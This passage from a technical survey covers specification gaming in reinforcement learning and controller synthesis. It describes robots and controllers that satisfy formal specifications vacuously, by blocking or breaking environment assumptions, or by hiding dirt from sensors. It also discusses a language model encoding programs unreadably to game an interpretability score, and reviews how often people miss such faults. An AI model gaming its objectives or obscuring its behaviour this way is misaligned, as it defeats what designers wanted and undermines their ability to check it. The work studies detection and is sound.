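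Algorithms can still reach the best policy in the long run. Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems with γ ever closer to 1, and prove that from some point on the policies are optimal. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) does without rewards. At stage k, its algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2^k, and takes enough samples to find a nearly optimal policy if that is so. Eventually the assumption is true and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. After that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages produce a wrong policy. Optimal policies emerged quickly on standard benchmarks. The paper shows how the turning point depends on the environment, but it depends on quantities that the user does not know, so the user cannot tell from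 the algorithm alone whether training has passed it.

One option is to change the specification. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) keeps the syntax of LTL but discounts the "always" and "eventually" operators, with the aim of keeping finite-sample guarantees. Early events again count for more, but now the designer has put that preference in the specification, where a reader can see it.

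### When the translation is faithful

If the translation is faithful and training has found an optimal policy, no other policy is more likely to satisfy the formula. Any remaining unwanted behaviour must come from the formula, the events it refers to or the limits of what is possible in the environment, so the designer no longer has to search the reward for loops like the courier's. This benefit is clearest in small, fully observed environments. Hahn and colleagues tested their 2018 method on 21 models, the largest of which had 122 states, and Le and colleagues' proofs also assume a finite number of states that the robot can observe fully.

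Even a faithful translation from formula to reward does not correct errors in event detectors. The cleaning robot that satisfied its formula by hiding dirt from a cheap sensor would still earn the maximum reward. The same errors would affect a controller synthesized from the formula without any reward.

A formula also does not rank the policies that satisfy it. A courier that delivers once a year satisfies "always eventually deliver". In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) therefore combine a formula with a reward and give the formula priority. In their example, a robot earns a reward for each patrol of four rooms, but a dangling wire blocks the short route. The robot can take a long detour on every round, or repair the wire with a one-in-five risk of breaking down permanently. Under discounted reward alone, the repair is worth the risk. When the formula "keep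 patrolling forever" had priority in training, the robot learned to take the detour.

They suggest the same remedy for Coast Runners, the racing game in which a boat circled forever to hit the same blocks. The boat would have to finish the race eventually and would maximise its points subject to that. But "eventually" sets no deadline. With γ = 0.99 and a steady stream of points, a boat that circled for 1,000 steps before finishing would collect more than 99.99% of the value of endless circling. Hahn and colleagues prove more generally that when the formula and the reward conflict in this way, there may be no best policy, because postponing the requirement a little longer always earns slightly more. Replacing "eventually" with "within 200 steps" would limit the circling and give the designer a requirement that finite training can guarantee.

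## Can a controller proved correct against its specification still game it?

Reactive synthesis constructs a controller directly from a formula, with a proof that the controller satisfies it in every permitted environment. This avoids the errors of translating the formula into a reward. But a controller can satisfy the formula by ensuring that the formula's obligations never apply. Synthesis tools regularly produce such controllers, and researchers have developed several ways to detect or prevent them.

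### Assumptions and guarantees

At each step of the synthesis game, the environment chooses the inputs, such as sensor readings, and the system then chooses the outputs, such as motor commands. The system wins if the whole run satisfies the formula. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does.

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, use the example of an arbiter that controls access to a data bus on a chip. Two devices can request the bus, and a third party can lock it:

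```
assumption:   always unlocked
guarantees:   always (request1 -> eventually grant1)
              always (request2 -> eventually grant2)
              always (locked -> no grants)
              always not (grant1 and grant2)
```

Without the assumption, no controller could meet the guarantees, because the third party could lock the bus for good while a request was waiting. Designers add assumptions to exclude such hopeless cases. The whole specification then has the form

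assumptions → guarantees,

and this implication is true whenever the assumptions are false.

For full LTL, synthesis can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Many tools therefore use a fragment called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Assumptions and guarantees in GR(1) can concern how a run starts, what holds at every step (safety) and what holds infinitely often (liveness). The liveness part looks like this, where GF p means "always eventually p":

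(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₙ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₘ)

A rule such as "every request is eventually granted" fits this form if we add a variable that records whether a request is waiting. The rule then becomes "infinitely often, no request is waiting". With N possible states, synthesis takes time proportional to at most n·m·N².

*Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019), which describes a specification language of the same name, uses a strict version of this implication. The system must obey its safety guarantees at every step until the environment breaks a starting condition or a safety assumption. If the environment breaks only a liveness assumption, the system no longer has to meet its liveness guarantees but must still meet its safety guarantees. A controller that exploits a liveness assumption will therefore not crash into anything, but it may stop doing useful work.

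Assumptions can also fail without the controller causing the failure. If somebody locks the arbiter's bus, the proof does not cover anything the arbiter does afterwards. Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose assumptions because they make synthesis succeed, even if those assumptions do not describe the real environment.

### Guarantees that never apply

A system in which nobody ever makes a request satisfies "every request is eventually granted", but only vacuously. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) describes a formula as vacuous for a system if some part of the formula makes no difference to whether the system satisfies it. In this example, that part is "eventually granted".

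Software can test for this by replacing the part with "false" and checking the system again:

```
original:  always (request -> eventually granted)
test:      always (request -> false)
```

The second formula holds only if no request ever occurs. If the system passes both checks, it satisfies the original vacuously. The definition of vacuity is more complicated when the same part occurs several times in a formula.

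The arbiter cannot cause this problem, because the devices determine when requests arrive. But suppose the designer adds a "ready" signal and lets the devices make requests only while it is on. A controller that never turns the signal on will receive no requests, so it satisfies both guarantees about requests.

Vacuity is common. Researchers at IBM reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. This figure comes from verification rather than synthesis, so it mostly reflects ordinary mistakes. A synthesis tool accepts any winning strategy, including a vacuous one. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that vacuous parts are also common in GR(1) specifications. Their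 software detects these parts and locates the cause.

### A robot that wins by parking

A controller can also win by making an assumption false, which is called assumption falsification. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, demonstrate it with two robots in a maze of six cells:

```
+--------------+-----------+--------------+
| robot's goal |  passage  | other's goal |
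+==== wall ====+           +==== wall ====+
| other's goal |  passage  | robot's goal |
+--------------+-----------+--------------+
```

The system controls one robot, which starts in the bottom right corner and has to visit both of its goals infinitely often. The environment controls the other, which starts in the bottom left. The two robots cannot occupy the same cell, and both have to use the passage in the middle to get from one row to the other. The task would be impossible if the environment's robot could stay in the passage forever, so the designer assumes that it also visits both of its goals infinitely often.

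A sensible strategy is to take turns. The robot waits until the other robot has moved up, enters the lower half of the passage, and waits again until the other robot reaches its goal in the top right. It then goes up and across to its own goal in the top left, and later returns in the same way.

Majumdar and colleagues gave this problem to slugs, a widely used GR(1) tool, and it produced a different strategy. If the other robot moves to the upper row, the controlled robot drives to the bottom left corner, which is one of the other robot's goals, and blocks it forever. If the other robot doesn't move at the start, the controlled robot parks in the passage and traps the other robot. Either way the assumption is false, so the implication is true and the proof is valid, even though the controlled robot never again visits both of its own goals.

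Anyone who watched the robots or drew the strategy as a diagram would notice the problem. But the strategy covers only a handful of situations, and controllers for real machines can be far larger.

### The forklift that stopped

*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) reports the results of using synthesis on a physical robot. The forklift had to carry cargo between stations without hitting obstacles. It had a sensor for stations, two distance sensors, an emergency button, two motors for the wheels and one for the fork.

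An early version of the specification included these two assumptions:

```
if the forklift stands still, the station sensor's reading does not change
if the forklift drives forward, it eventually leaves the station
```

Both assumptions are reasonable, but the synthesized controller sometimes drove forward at a station and, if it was still there one step later, stopped forever. Once it had driven forward, the second assumption required it to leave the station eventually, but standing still ensured that the sensor would keep reporting a station. The environment could therefore not satisfy both assumptions, so the controller no longer had to deliver any cargo.

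To find the cause, Maoz and Ringert had their tool label every transition in the controller with the reason for including it: to reach one of the system's goals, to work towards one, or to prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption. This controller had 80 states, so they could trace the behaviour to the two assumptions and reword the second. Other assumptions in the final specification contain an exception to prevent this behaviour. For example, a loaded forklift that drives forward is assumed to eventually find a station "unless it stops or goes backward", so stopping no longer breaks the assumption.

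The final specification had seven assumptions and 12 guarantees. With 23 yes-or-no variables, there were about 8.4 million possible states, and the tool took two seconds to produce a controller with 3,412 states. A second variant, which ran without pauses between steps, had 2,888 states. Maoz and Ringert report that the controllers had become too large to inspect by hand. They could still read the few pages of specification, but the controller was readable only in the sense that each of its thousands of transitions had a defined meaning.

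Reading a smaller controller did not always help either. The designers first assumed that turning would always clear the distance sensor. They inspected the resulting controller, found nothing wrong and installed it on the forklift, which turned and stopped in a corner, facing another wall. They then assumed only that turning would eventually clear the sensor, and the next controller turned once and waited for the obstacle to go away.

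False sensor readings also caused trouble in the variant without pauses. The specification assumed that the forklift would meet at most two low obstacles between stations. When an unsteady distance reading made one obstacle look like several, it broke this assumption, and the forklift kept driving forward without stopping for obstacles. This was not an exploit, because the controller did not cause the assumption to fail. But once a safety assumption is broken, the controller no longer has to meet its guarantees, including the safety ones.

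### Testing with an impossible goal

Klein and Pnueli proposed a way to detect assumption falsification in 2010. They call a specification well-separated if the system cannot force the environment to break its assumptions. Later work made the test practical for GR(1), and it reuses the ordinary synthesis algorithm:

1. Keep all the assumptions.
2. Remove the system's starting conditions and safety guarantees, so that it can make any move.
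3. Replace its liveness guarantees with GF false, a goal that nothing can achieve.
4. Check whether the system can still win from any state that the environment's rules allow the game to reach.

The test replaces the system's goal with "false", which is impossible to satisfy, so the system can win only by making an assumption false. In the maze it wins by parking, so the specification is not well-separated. The test resembles the one for vacuity, which also replaces the part that ought to matter with "false".

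*On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) extended this test to also show how the system could break the assumptions. Maoz and Ringert's software finds a minimal set of assumptions that together cause the fault. For the forklift, such a set would presumably contain the two assumptions about the station, which they had earlier found by tracing the controller. They applied the software to 79 specifications and concluded that the fault is common.

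A designer can often repair the specification by rewording an assumption, as with the forklift, but this is harder for the maze. Adding a guarantee that forbids parking might improve the controller, but it would not change the test's result, because the test ignores guarantees. The designer would need an assumption that requires the other robot to clear the passage and stays true even if the first robot blocks the other's path. Changing the synthesis algorithm may be easier.

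### Controllers that leave the environment a way out

Requiring both the assumptions and the guarantees to hold, in place of the implication, would not work. The robot in the maze cannot make the other robot move, so no controller could ensure both.

Majumdar and colleagues add a weaker condition called non-conflictingness. After any finite sequence of moves that can occur under the controller, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its liveness assumptions. A robot that parks forever in the other's corner violates this condition as soon as it parks. With this condition, their algorithm found the strategy of taking turns.

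In theory, the extra condition adds little computation. The standard GR(1) algorithm uses three nested loops to adjust sets of states until they stop changing. The new algorithm uses four, but its worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states. If the environment satisfies its assumptions whenever it can, the resulting controller ensures that both the assumptions and the guarantees hold.

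A designer cannot get the same effect by writing a better LTL formula, because an LTL formula is true or false of one run at a time, and non-conflictingness depends on what else could have happened. Suppose a robot controls a door, and the designer assumes that a visitor comes through infinitely often. A controller that never opens the door makes this impossible. Yet each of its runs could also come from an acceptable controller, one that would have opened the door if the visitor had knocked at different times. A formula that accepts all acceptable controllers must therefore accept every run of the controller that never opens the door, which means it accepts that controller too.

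This example also shows a limit of the condition, which requires only that the outcome stay possible, however inconvenient it is to reach. A controller that opened the door only after a thousand knocks would satisfy the condition, because the visitor could always knock a thousand times.

In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert synthesize "kind" controllers, which do not prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions, even where they could. The paper also gives quick tests for the fault in a specification.

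Sometimes no such controller exists, because the system can win only by breaking an assumption. The arbiter provides an example. Georgescu and colleagues consider how to weaken its assumption after somebody has locked the bus. One option is to assume that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, in which case the arbiter can simply wait. Another is to assume that the bus is locked only while nobody has access to it:

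```
always ((grant1 or grant2) -> unlocked)
```

They point out that the specification then remains realizable with all its guarantees. But the new assumption lets the third party lock the bus forever while a request is waiting. If we read the specification as a plain implication, the arbiter can win only by granting access to the locked bus, which violates the guarantee about locked buses but makes the assumption false at the same moment. A designer who checked only realizability would not notice the difference between the two options.

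### Supervisors that give up

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of writing specifications for synthesized supervisors. A supervisor chooses a robot's next high-level action, such as "move" or "grab item", and responds when the action reports success or failure. The paper makes six comparisons across four domains: two versions each of a coffee machine and a simulated delivery robot, plus a river-crossing puzzle and a quadcopter that flies through gates.

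A supervisor cannot guarantee to finish a task if its actions may fail forever. The designer therefore wants to assume that an action eventually succeeds if the robot keeps trying. Conner and colleagues first wrote this assumption for each action as

GF (not active or completed at the next step).

This assumption was too weak for the river puzzle and the delivery robot. After a failed move, the robot had to log the failure, and the move was not active during that step. That inactive step was enough to satisfy the assumption, so the environment could make every move fail. The specifications were unrealizable.

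The natural repair is a "pending" flag, which turns on when the robot tries an action and turns off only when the action succeeds:

GF (not pending or completed at the next step)

The flag stays on while the robot logs a failure, so the environment can no longer satisfy the assumption that way, and this made the specifications realizable. But the supervisor controls whether the robot tries again. If it stops retrying after a failure, the flag stays on forever, and the action cannot succeed because the robot is not attempting it. The environment then has no way to satisfy the assumption, so the specification no longer requires the supervisor to finish the task.

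In one of the resulting strategies, the delivery robot can enter a cycle of three states in which it keeps trying to put an item down, never moves again, and so cannot finish the task. Conner and colleagues found such traps in all 44 trials of this formulation for the simpler delivery robot, which covered two ways of encoding the actions and 22 orders of declaring the variables. The formulation also produced traps in the one completed trial for the delivery robot with doors, and for the quadcopter under both encodings.

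The table below counts the specifications that their software generated and fully checked for well-separation. It leaves out the basic coffee machine, whose actions cannot fail.

| Domain | Specifications | Not well-separated | Produced a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine with failures | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| River crossing | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Delivery robot | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Delivery robot with doors | 5 | 5 | 1 |
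| Quadcopter | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 37 | 21 | 5 |

All five specifications that produced a trap had failed the well-separation test. Of the other 16 that failed, five were unrealizable and 11 produced strategies without a trap. The specifications are variants of a few designs, chosen for comparison, so these totals do not show how common the fault is elsewhere.

Some of the failures were false alarms. The delivery specifications assumed that the robot never carries two items at once. A guarantee stopped the supervisor from grabbing a second item, but the test removes guarantees, so the system could break the assumption during the test. Conner and colleagues reworded the assumption to refer to the next step instead of the current one. This did not change any of the strategies, but four of the eight specifications for the simpler delivery robot now passed, while the two that produced traps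 still failed.

### Auditing the finished controller

Because a specification can fail the test and still produce a usable controller, Conner and colleagues also check the controller itself. Their auditor goes through the state machine that the synthesis tool produces and looks for three kinds of fault:

- violations of the rules for actions and outcomes, such as starting two actions at once
- dead ends, which are states with no next step
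- cycles from which no path leads to the designer's goal

The last check is a graph search much like the one for loops that yield reward in the courier's reward machine. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions, so it can check controllers too large for a person to read. If the auditor finds a fault, the software stops before it builds an executable controller.

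Conner and colleagues had already seen the trap when they inspected an early strategy by hand, which led them to automate the check. A readable controller therefore helped them find the first case. Memory use and checking time would not have revealed it. For the delivery robot, the faulty formulation's memory use was within 6% of a sound one's, and it took between 1.4 and 2 times as long to check for realizability.

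They also tested an obvious repair, a guarantee that the robot keeps retrying any pending action:

GF (not pending or active)

In the two cases they tried, this did not change the strategy, and the delivery robot's trap remained. The new guarantee is a liveness guarantee, so it applies only if the assumptions about the environment hold, and the supervisor avoids it by breaking the same assumption as before. A safety rule about retrying or aborting would still apply, but they leave that design for others to try.

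Another formulation avoided the traps by removing the assumption altogether and weakening the guarantee:

GF (goal reached or an attempt fails)

Under this formulation, the supervisor has no assumption about retries that it could break. Without the pending flag, it was the only formulation that produced executable controllers within the time limits in all six comparisons, under both encodings. All of these controllers passed the audit.

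However, the new guarantee requires less. If attempts keep failing from time to time, the supervisor never has to reach the goal, even if many other attempts succeed. Such a supervisor may still pass the auditor, which allows any cycle that has an exit towards the goal, even if the robot could stay in the cycle forever. For the quadcopter, the designers defined the goal as "finished or failed", so a supervisor that aborted every flight could pass. The auditor also does not test for non-conflictingness, which would exclude the traps in which the supervisor stops retrying, because the environment can no longer satisfy its assumption there.

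### Faults with nothing to compare

Software can search for vacuity, assumption falsification and traps because each has a formal definition. To do so, it compares things the designer has already supplied, such as the assumptions, guarantees, controller and goal. If the designer leaves out a requirement, the software can't check the controller against it.

One synthesized controller for the forklift raised the fork when it was already carrying cargo, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. The specification did not forbid raising the fork twice. Maoz and Ringert then added a guarantee that the forklift never lifts while loaded and never drops cargo that it doesn't have. Their earlier account of the project lists this rule among the informal requirements, so the designers may have known about it but not yet put it into the formula.

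The cleaning robot from the first section shows how one behaviour can contain both kinds of fault. Its formula was

```
always (pickup -> eventually deliver)
and ((not dock) until clean)
```

and a robot that covered all the dirt with rugs satisfied it. A vacuity check would flag the first line. The robot never picks anything up, so the line would still hold with "false" in place of "eventually deliver". But the second line would pass the check. The robot does stay off its dock until the sensor reports that the room is clean, and the line would fail with "false" in place of "clean". Nothing in the formula indicates that the sensor misses dirt under a rug.

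Exceptions in a guarantee raise a similar problem. The forklift's main guarantee was that, infinitely often, it drops cargo, somebody presses the emergency button, or there is a low obstacle in its way. Maoz and Ringert included the last two because the forklift cannot deliver cargo while it is blocked. But a forklift that stopped in front of a box and waited would satisfy the guarantee for as long as the box stayed there, without breaking any assumption. Software could list such behaviours, but someone who understands the formula and knows what the forklift is for would have to decide which are acceptable.

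## How well do people find faults in programs and formal specifications?

Deciding whether a formula permits unwanted behaviour is hard even for a small task. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to do this for a game of capture the flag on a grid, and their answers were right only 45% of the time. Experiments with readable policies have mostly tested whether people understand a program, which is only part of finding its faults.

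### Which formulas guarantee a win?

In the game, the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Participants saw a map and a specification, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measurements and time limits to the operators of LTL. Here is an invented example for a player who starts at home:

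```
eventually, within 20 steps:   at the flag
eventually, within 30 steps:   at home
always, for 30 steps:          more than one cell from red
```

The specification is flawed because the player is already at home at step 0, which makes the second line true before anyone moves. A player who walks to the flag and stays there meets all three requirements but loses. The designer should have required the player to reach the flag within 20 steps and then get home within 10 more. A planner could game any specification with a flaw like this, so the experiment also measured how well people notice that a specification can be gamed.

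Each participant judged 30 of the 60 specifications, choosing from three answers: every permitted plan wins (the specification is valid), no plan can meet the specification, or some permitted plan loses. Participants averaged 13.6 correct answers (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the average participant.

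People tended to judge specifications valid. They were usually right about the valid ones, but they were wrong more often than right about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This approach can miss exploits, because a single losing plan makes a specification faulty, however many winning plans it allows.

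Participants saw the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain their errors. Length and nesting made no significant difference either, though none of the specifications had more than 49 symbols.

Participants familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but the 13 who knew the field well were very confident in both their right and wrong answers. Across all participants, confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A designer therefore can't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which approvals to trust.

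The participants were new to the task, and a mistake cost them less than a dollar. Engineers who check a real robot know the system better and have more to lose, but their specifications are usually longer. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

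### Drawing examples before answering

In a follow-up experiment, reported in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder about each specification. They recruited 55 people for a simpler game, in which the player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one cell of a red player. Before answering, two groups had to draw either three paths that met the specification and won, if they thought it was valid, or one that met it and lost, if they thought it was invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

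The control group, which drew nothing, was right 62% of the time. The groups that drew paths scored 66% without the software and 67% with it, and took about twice as long. The differences in accuracy were not significant, but with only 13 to 15 people per group after exclusions, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The overall score of 65% is not comparable with the earlier 45% because participants now had only two answers to choose from. Participants did not show the earlier tendency to approve faulty specifications.

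The paths participants drew help explain why drawing them made so little difference. Without the software, 34% of the paths broke the specification, so many participants had misunderstood it or were not trying. But people could also draw correct paths and still miss the fault. When a specification was invalid, participants who misjudged it were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. Three winning paths may be easy to find even when the specification also allows a losing one.

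One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for ways it could get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such cases, or having software generate them. They also wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who look for ways around rules for a living, would do better than experts in logic.

### Formulas that do not say what their writers meant

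Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people misunderstand linear temporal logic (LTL), which is used to write formal specifications. The study followed a colloquium where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before.

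Writing formulas was harder than reading them. Students in two successive years got 23% and 24% of the answers wrong when they translated formulas into English, and the researchers got 15% wrong. When translating English into formulas, both groups of students got 47% wrong and the researchers got 28% wrong.

The most common writing error was to leave out an "always". For the cleaning robot from the first section, the result could look like this:

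```
intended:  always (pickup -> eventually deliver)
written:   pickup -> eventually deliver
```

Without "always", the rule applies only to the first step. A robot that picks nothing up in that step satisfies the rule, even if it then collects dirt for the rest of the run and never delivers any.

The most common misreading involved "until". About half of the 57 students in one round thought that "p until q" could be true even if q never happened. On that reading, the cleaning robot's other rule, "(not dock) until clean", would allow it to stay off its dock forever without cleaning the room. Translating a formula into English does not always expose such errors, because "red is on until green is on" can have either meaning. Greenman and colleagues therefore also asked whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula.

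A formula can also fail to require anything at all. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise requirements such as this one: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One participant with a background in formal logic wrote, in effect:

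```
eventually, within 30 seconds:
    (speed > 100  ->  always, for the next 20 seconds: speed > 100)
```

If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the condition before the arrow is false at that moment, so the implication is true and the formula is satisfied. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the 20 seconds after the start, which also satisfies the formula. Every possible drive therefore passes, including one in which the car never moves. Replacing the arrow with "and" would fix the formula.

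Software can catch this mistake. Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that looks for formulas that are always true or never true, redundant requirements, and parts of a formula that make no difference. They acknowledge that it finds only some faults. The cleaning robot's rule without "always" would presumably pass, because it is a sensible formula that means something other than what was intended.

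Training may reduce these errors. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an online tutor that offers learners wrong answers based on known misconceptions and then explains their mistakes. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly, most often because of confusion about "always". *Tempus fugit* (2026) uses a computer game to teach people to read temporal logic. But people who understand a formula can still fail to see what it permits, as the overconfident experts in the capture-the-flag experiment did.

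### Judging examples instead of formulas

People may do better if they judge behaviour and leave the logic to software. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool built for this purpose. The user describes a requirement in English, and a language model proposes several formal versions. PICK then finds examples on which these candidates disagree and asks the user to accept or reject each example. It normally drops a candidate after two judgements against it, and continues until one or none is left.

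Suppose the requirement is that a red light is on at exactly one step, not necessarily the first. Two candidates, based on an example in Prasad, Greenman and colleagues' *Eventually, Understanding* (2026), are:

```
A:  red and eventually always (not red)
B:  (not red) until (red and, from the next step, always (not red))
```

Candidate A requires the red light to be on at the first step and lets it stay on for several steps. Candidate B is correct. Only B accepts a sequence in which the light is off, then on, then off for good, and only A accepts one in which the light is on for two steps and then off for good. A user who has never seen a temporal operator can judge whether each sequence is correct.

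The developers tested the tool most directly with regular expressions, short formulas that describe patterns of text. One group read a list of candidate expressions and chose from it. The other two groups judged examples, one with the candidates visible and the other with them hidden. The table gives the percentage of each 50-person group that reached the right result.

| Pattern | Read the candidates | Judged examples, candidates visible | Judged examples, candidates hidden |
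|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a's and b's with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (every candidate was wrong) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The gains were large for words and dates. For times, only the group that couldn't see the candidates did significantly better than the readers, and variable names showed no significant difference. Seeing the candidates as well as the examples made no significant difference on any pattern.

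The dates problem most closely resembles the task of detecting a faulty specification, because the right response was to reject every candidate. Only about a quarter of the people who read the regular expressions did so, compared with about two thirds of those who judged examples. The expressions were a line or two long and dates are familiar, so neither length nor an unfamiliar subject explains the readers' poor result.

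For LTL, participants who knew essentially nothing about the logic did as well as people trained in it. They made a median of 8 judgements when there were three candidates and 13 when there were nine. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) extends this idea with software that can start with millions of formulas and removes those that conflict with the user's judgements. Users can also explain their concerns in ordinary language.

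These methods depend on the right examples. PICK looks for cases where its candidates disagree, so if they all share a fault, it may never show an example that reveals it. The examples also consist of named events, so a user who saw "clean" at the end of a sequence would approve it, with no way to know that the dirt was under a rug.

### Do people understand readable policies?

Research on programs as policies has rarely tested their readability. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis point out in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability* that earlier work mostly printed a few programs and declared them interpretable. They ran two user studies, one with 33 people on Karel programs and one with 60 people on programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game. Participants learned the policy language from a tutorial. They then rated each program's interpretability from 1 to 5 and, after each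 rating, chose which of several videos showed the program's behaviour.

| Karel task | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 4.3 | 75% |
| Maze | 4.0 | 69% |
| TopOff | 3.1 | 31% |
| FourCorners | 2.9 | 56% |
| Seeder | 2.5 | 66% |

People understood some of the five programs much better than others, even though all five came from the same search method and language. Their ratings also didn't reliably reflect their understanding. TopOff and Seeder had similar ratings, but twice as many people identified Seeder's behaviour. The questions may explain part of this gap, since some participants said they could easily rule out wrong videos for Seeder.

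In MicroRTS, participants answered 56% and 59% of questions correctly for the two original programs. Bashir and colleagues then added code that did not affect behaviour, like the junk that accumulates in evolved programs. Ratings fell significantly, from 3.9 for both programs to 3.4 and 3.2. Correct answers fell to 49% and 40%, but this drop was not significant.

The LINT score was proposed as an automatic substitute for such studies because they are expensive. A language model describes in ordinary English what a program does, without giving instructions for writing it. A second model writes a new program from that description alone, and the score measures how closely the two programs' behaviour matches. In Karel, the score had a correlation of 0.45 with people's ratings but only 0.20 with whether they chose the right video. In MicroRTS, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.13. When a language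 model was simply asked to rate the programs, its ratings predicted people's ratings no better than chance.

The LINT score can be gamed. Bashir and colleagues warn against using it as a training objective, because the first model might learn to encode the program in a form that the second can decode but people can't read. The score also doesn't measure whether a program does what its designer wanted. The cleaning robot's exploit, "cover any dirt you find", would probably score very well, since it is easy to describe and rebuild.

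The user studies have the same limit, because participants had to identify what a program did but not whether anything was wrong with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found that people can understand a model better without getting better at spotting its errors. Across a series of experiments, 3,800 participants saw apartment prices predicted by simple models, and some also saw how the model calculated each price. Seeing the calculation helped people predict the output of models with few inputs. But people who saw a model's calculation were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The experiments did not involve policies or exploits, but the result is a good reason to test fault-finding directly.

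### Programs that nobody has tried to read

Papers that introduce newer methods, such as *Scheduling That Speaks*, still tend not to include studies of human readers. When researchers do find a fault by reading a policy, the policy is often their own, as with the SCoBots team's Pong agent.

Trees as large as the one Bastani and colleagues extracted for a running robot are hard to read. Pruning can make them easier to follow, but if it removes rarely used branches, it may also remove a rare exploit. That is helpful if the designer deploys the pruned tree. If the designer deploys the original and reads only the pruned version, they will miss the exploit, which is still in the deployed policy.

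A small number of rules also doesn't guarantee that people can read them. Some trees branch on weighted sums of many inputs, and Bashir and colleagues expect that most programmers could not follow a chain of these. Such trees can express the same policies as ReLU networks, so calling all of them readable would mean calling the networks readable too.

### Planting an exploit

None of these experiments tests whether people find a planted exploit more often by reading a program than by watching a neural network act. The trial outlined earlier would train trees and networks on the same faulty reward. In a simpler version, the experimenter would write a program, then train a network to behave identically in every test situation. One group would read the program, another would watch recordings of the network, and a third would do both. Any difference between the groups would then come from what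 they could see, not from one policy being worse than the other.

The choice of exploit would matter a great deal. Watching is enough to catch a cleaning robot that covers all its dirt. A better test of reading is an exploit that seldom appears:

```
dirt here, and bin more than 7 moves away  ->  cover
dirt here                                  ->  vacuum and take to bin
otherwise                                  ->  move to nearest uncovered dirt
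```

On a five-by-five grid with the bin in one corner, only the opposite corner is more than seven moves away. If four patches of dirt land at random on the other 24 cells, one layout in six has dirt in that corner. The exploit is visible in the first line of the program, but a person who only watches three recordings has a (5/6)³ ≈ 58% chance of never seeing it.

The word "cover" makes the fault too easy to find, so some versions should use a neutral name or spread the exploit over several lines. GPT-5's logic rules for the train puzzles looked like real rules even though they only listed the examples. Programs should also vary in length, from a few lines to hundreds. Participants should know what the robot is for, but not what kind of fault to expect, and they should not have designed the policy language.

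As in the earlier trial, some of the policies must be honest, so that the score can take false alarms into account. One simple measure is

detection = share of exploits flagged − share of honest policies flagged.

Suppose readers flag 70% of the exploits and 40% of the honest policies, while viewers flag 50% and 10%. The readers find more exploits, but the viewers score higher, 0.4 to 0.3, when the false alarm rate is subtracted from the detection rate. Participants should also have to explain what is wrong, so that a lucky guess does not count as a discovery.

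The experiment would need to be larger than most of those above. If one group found 50% of the exploits and the other found 65%, it would need about 170 independent judgements of exploits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each person could judge several policies, but judgements by the same person are not fully independent, so the total would have to be higher.

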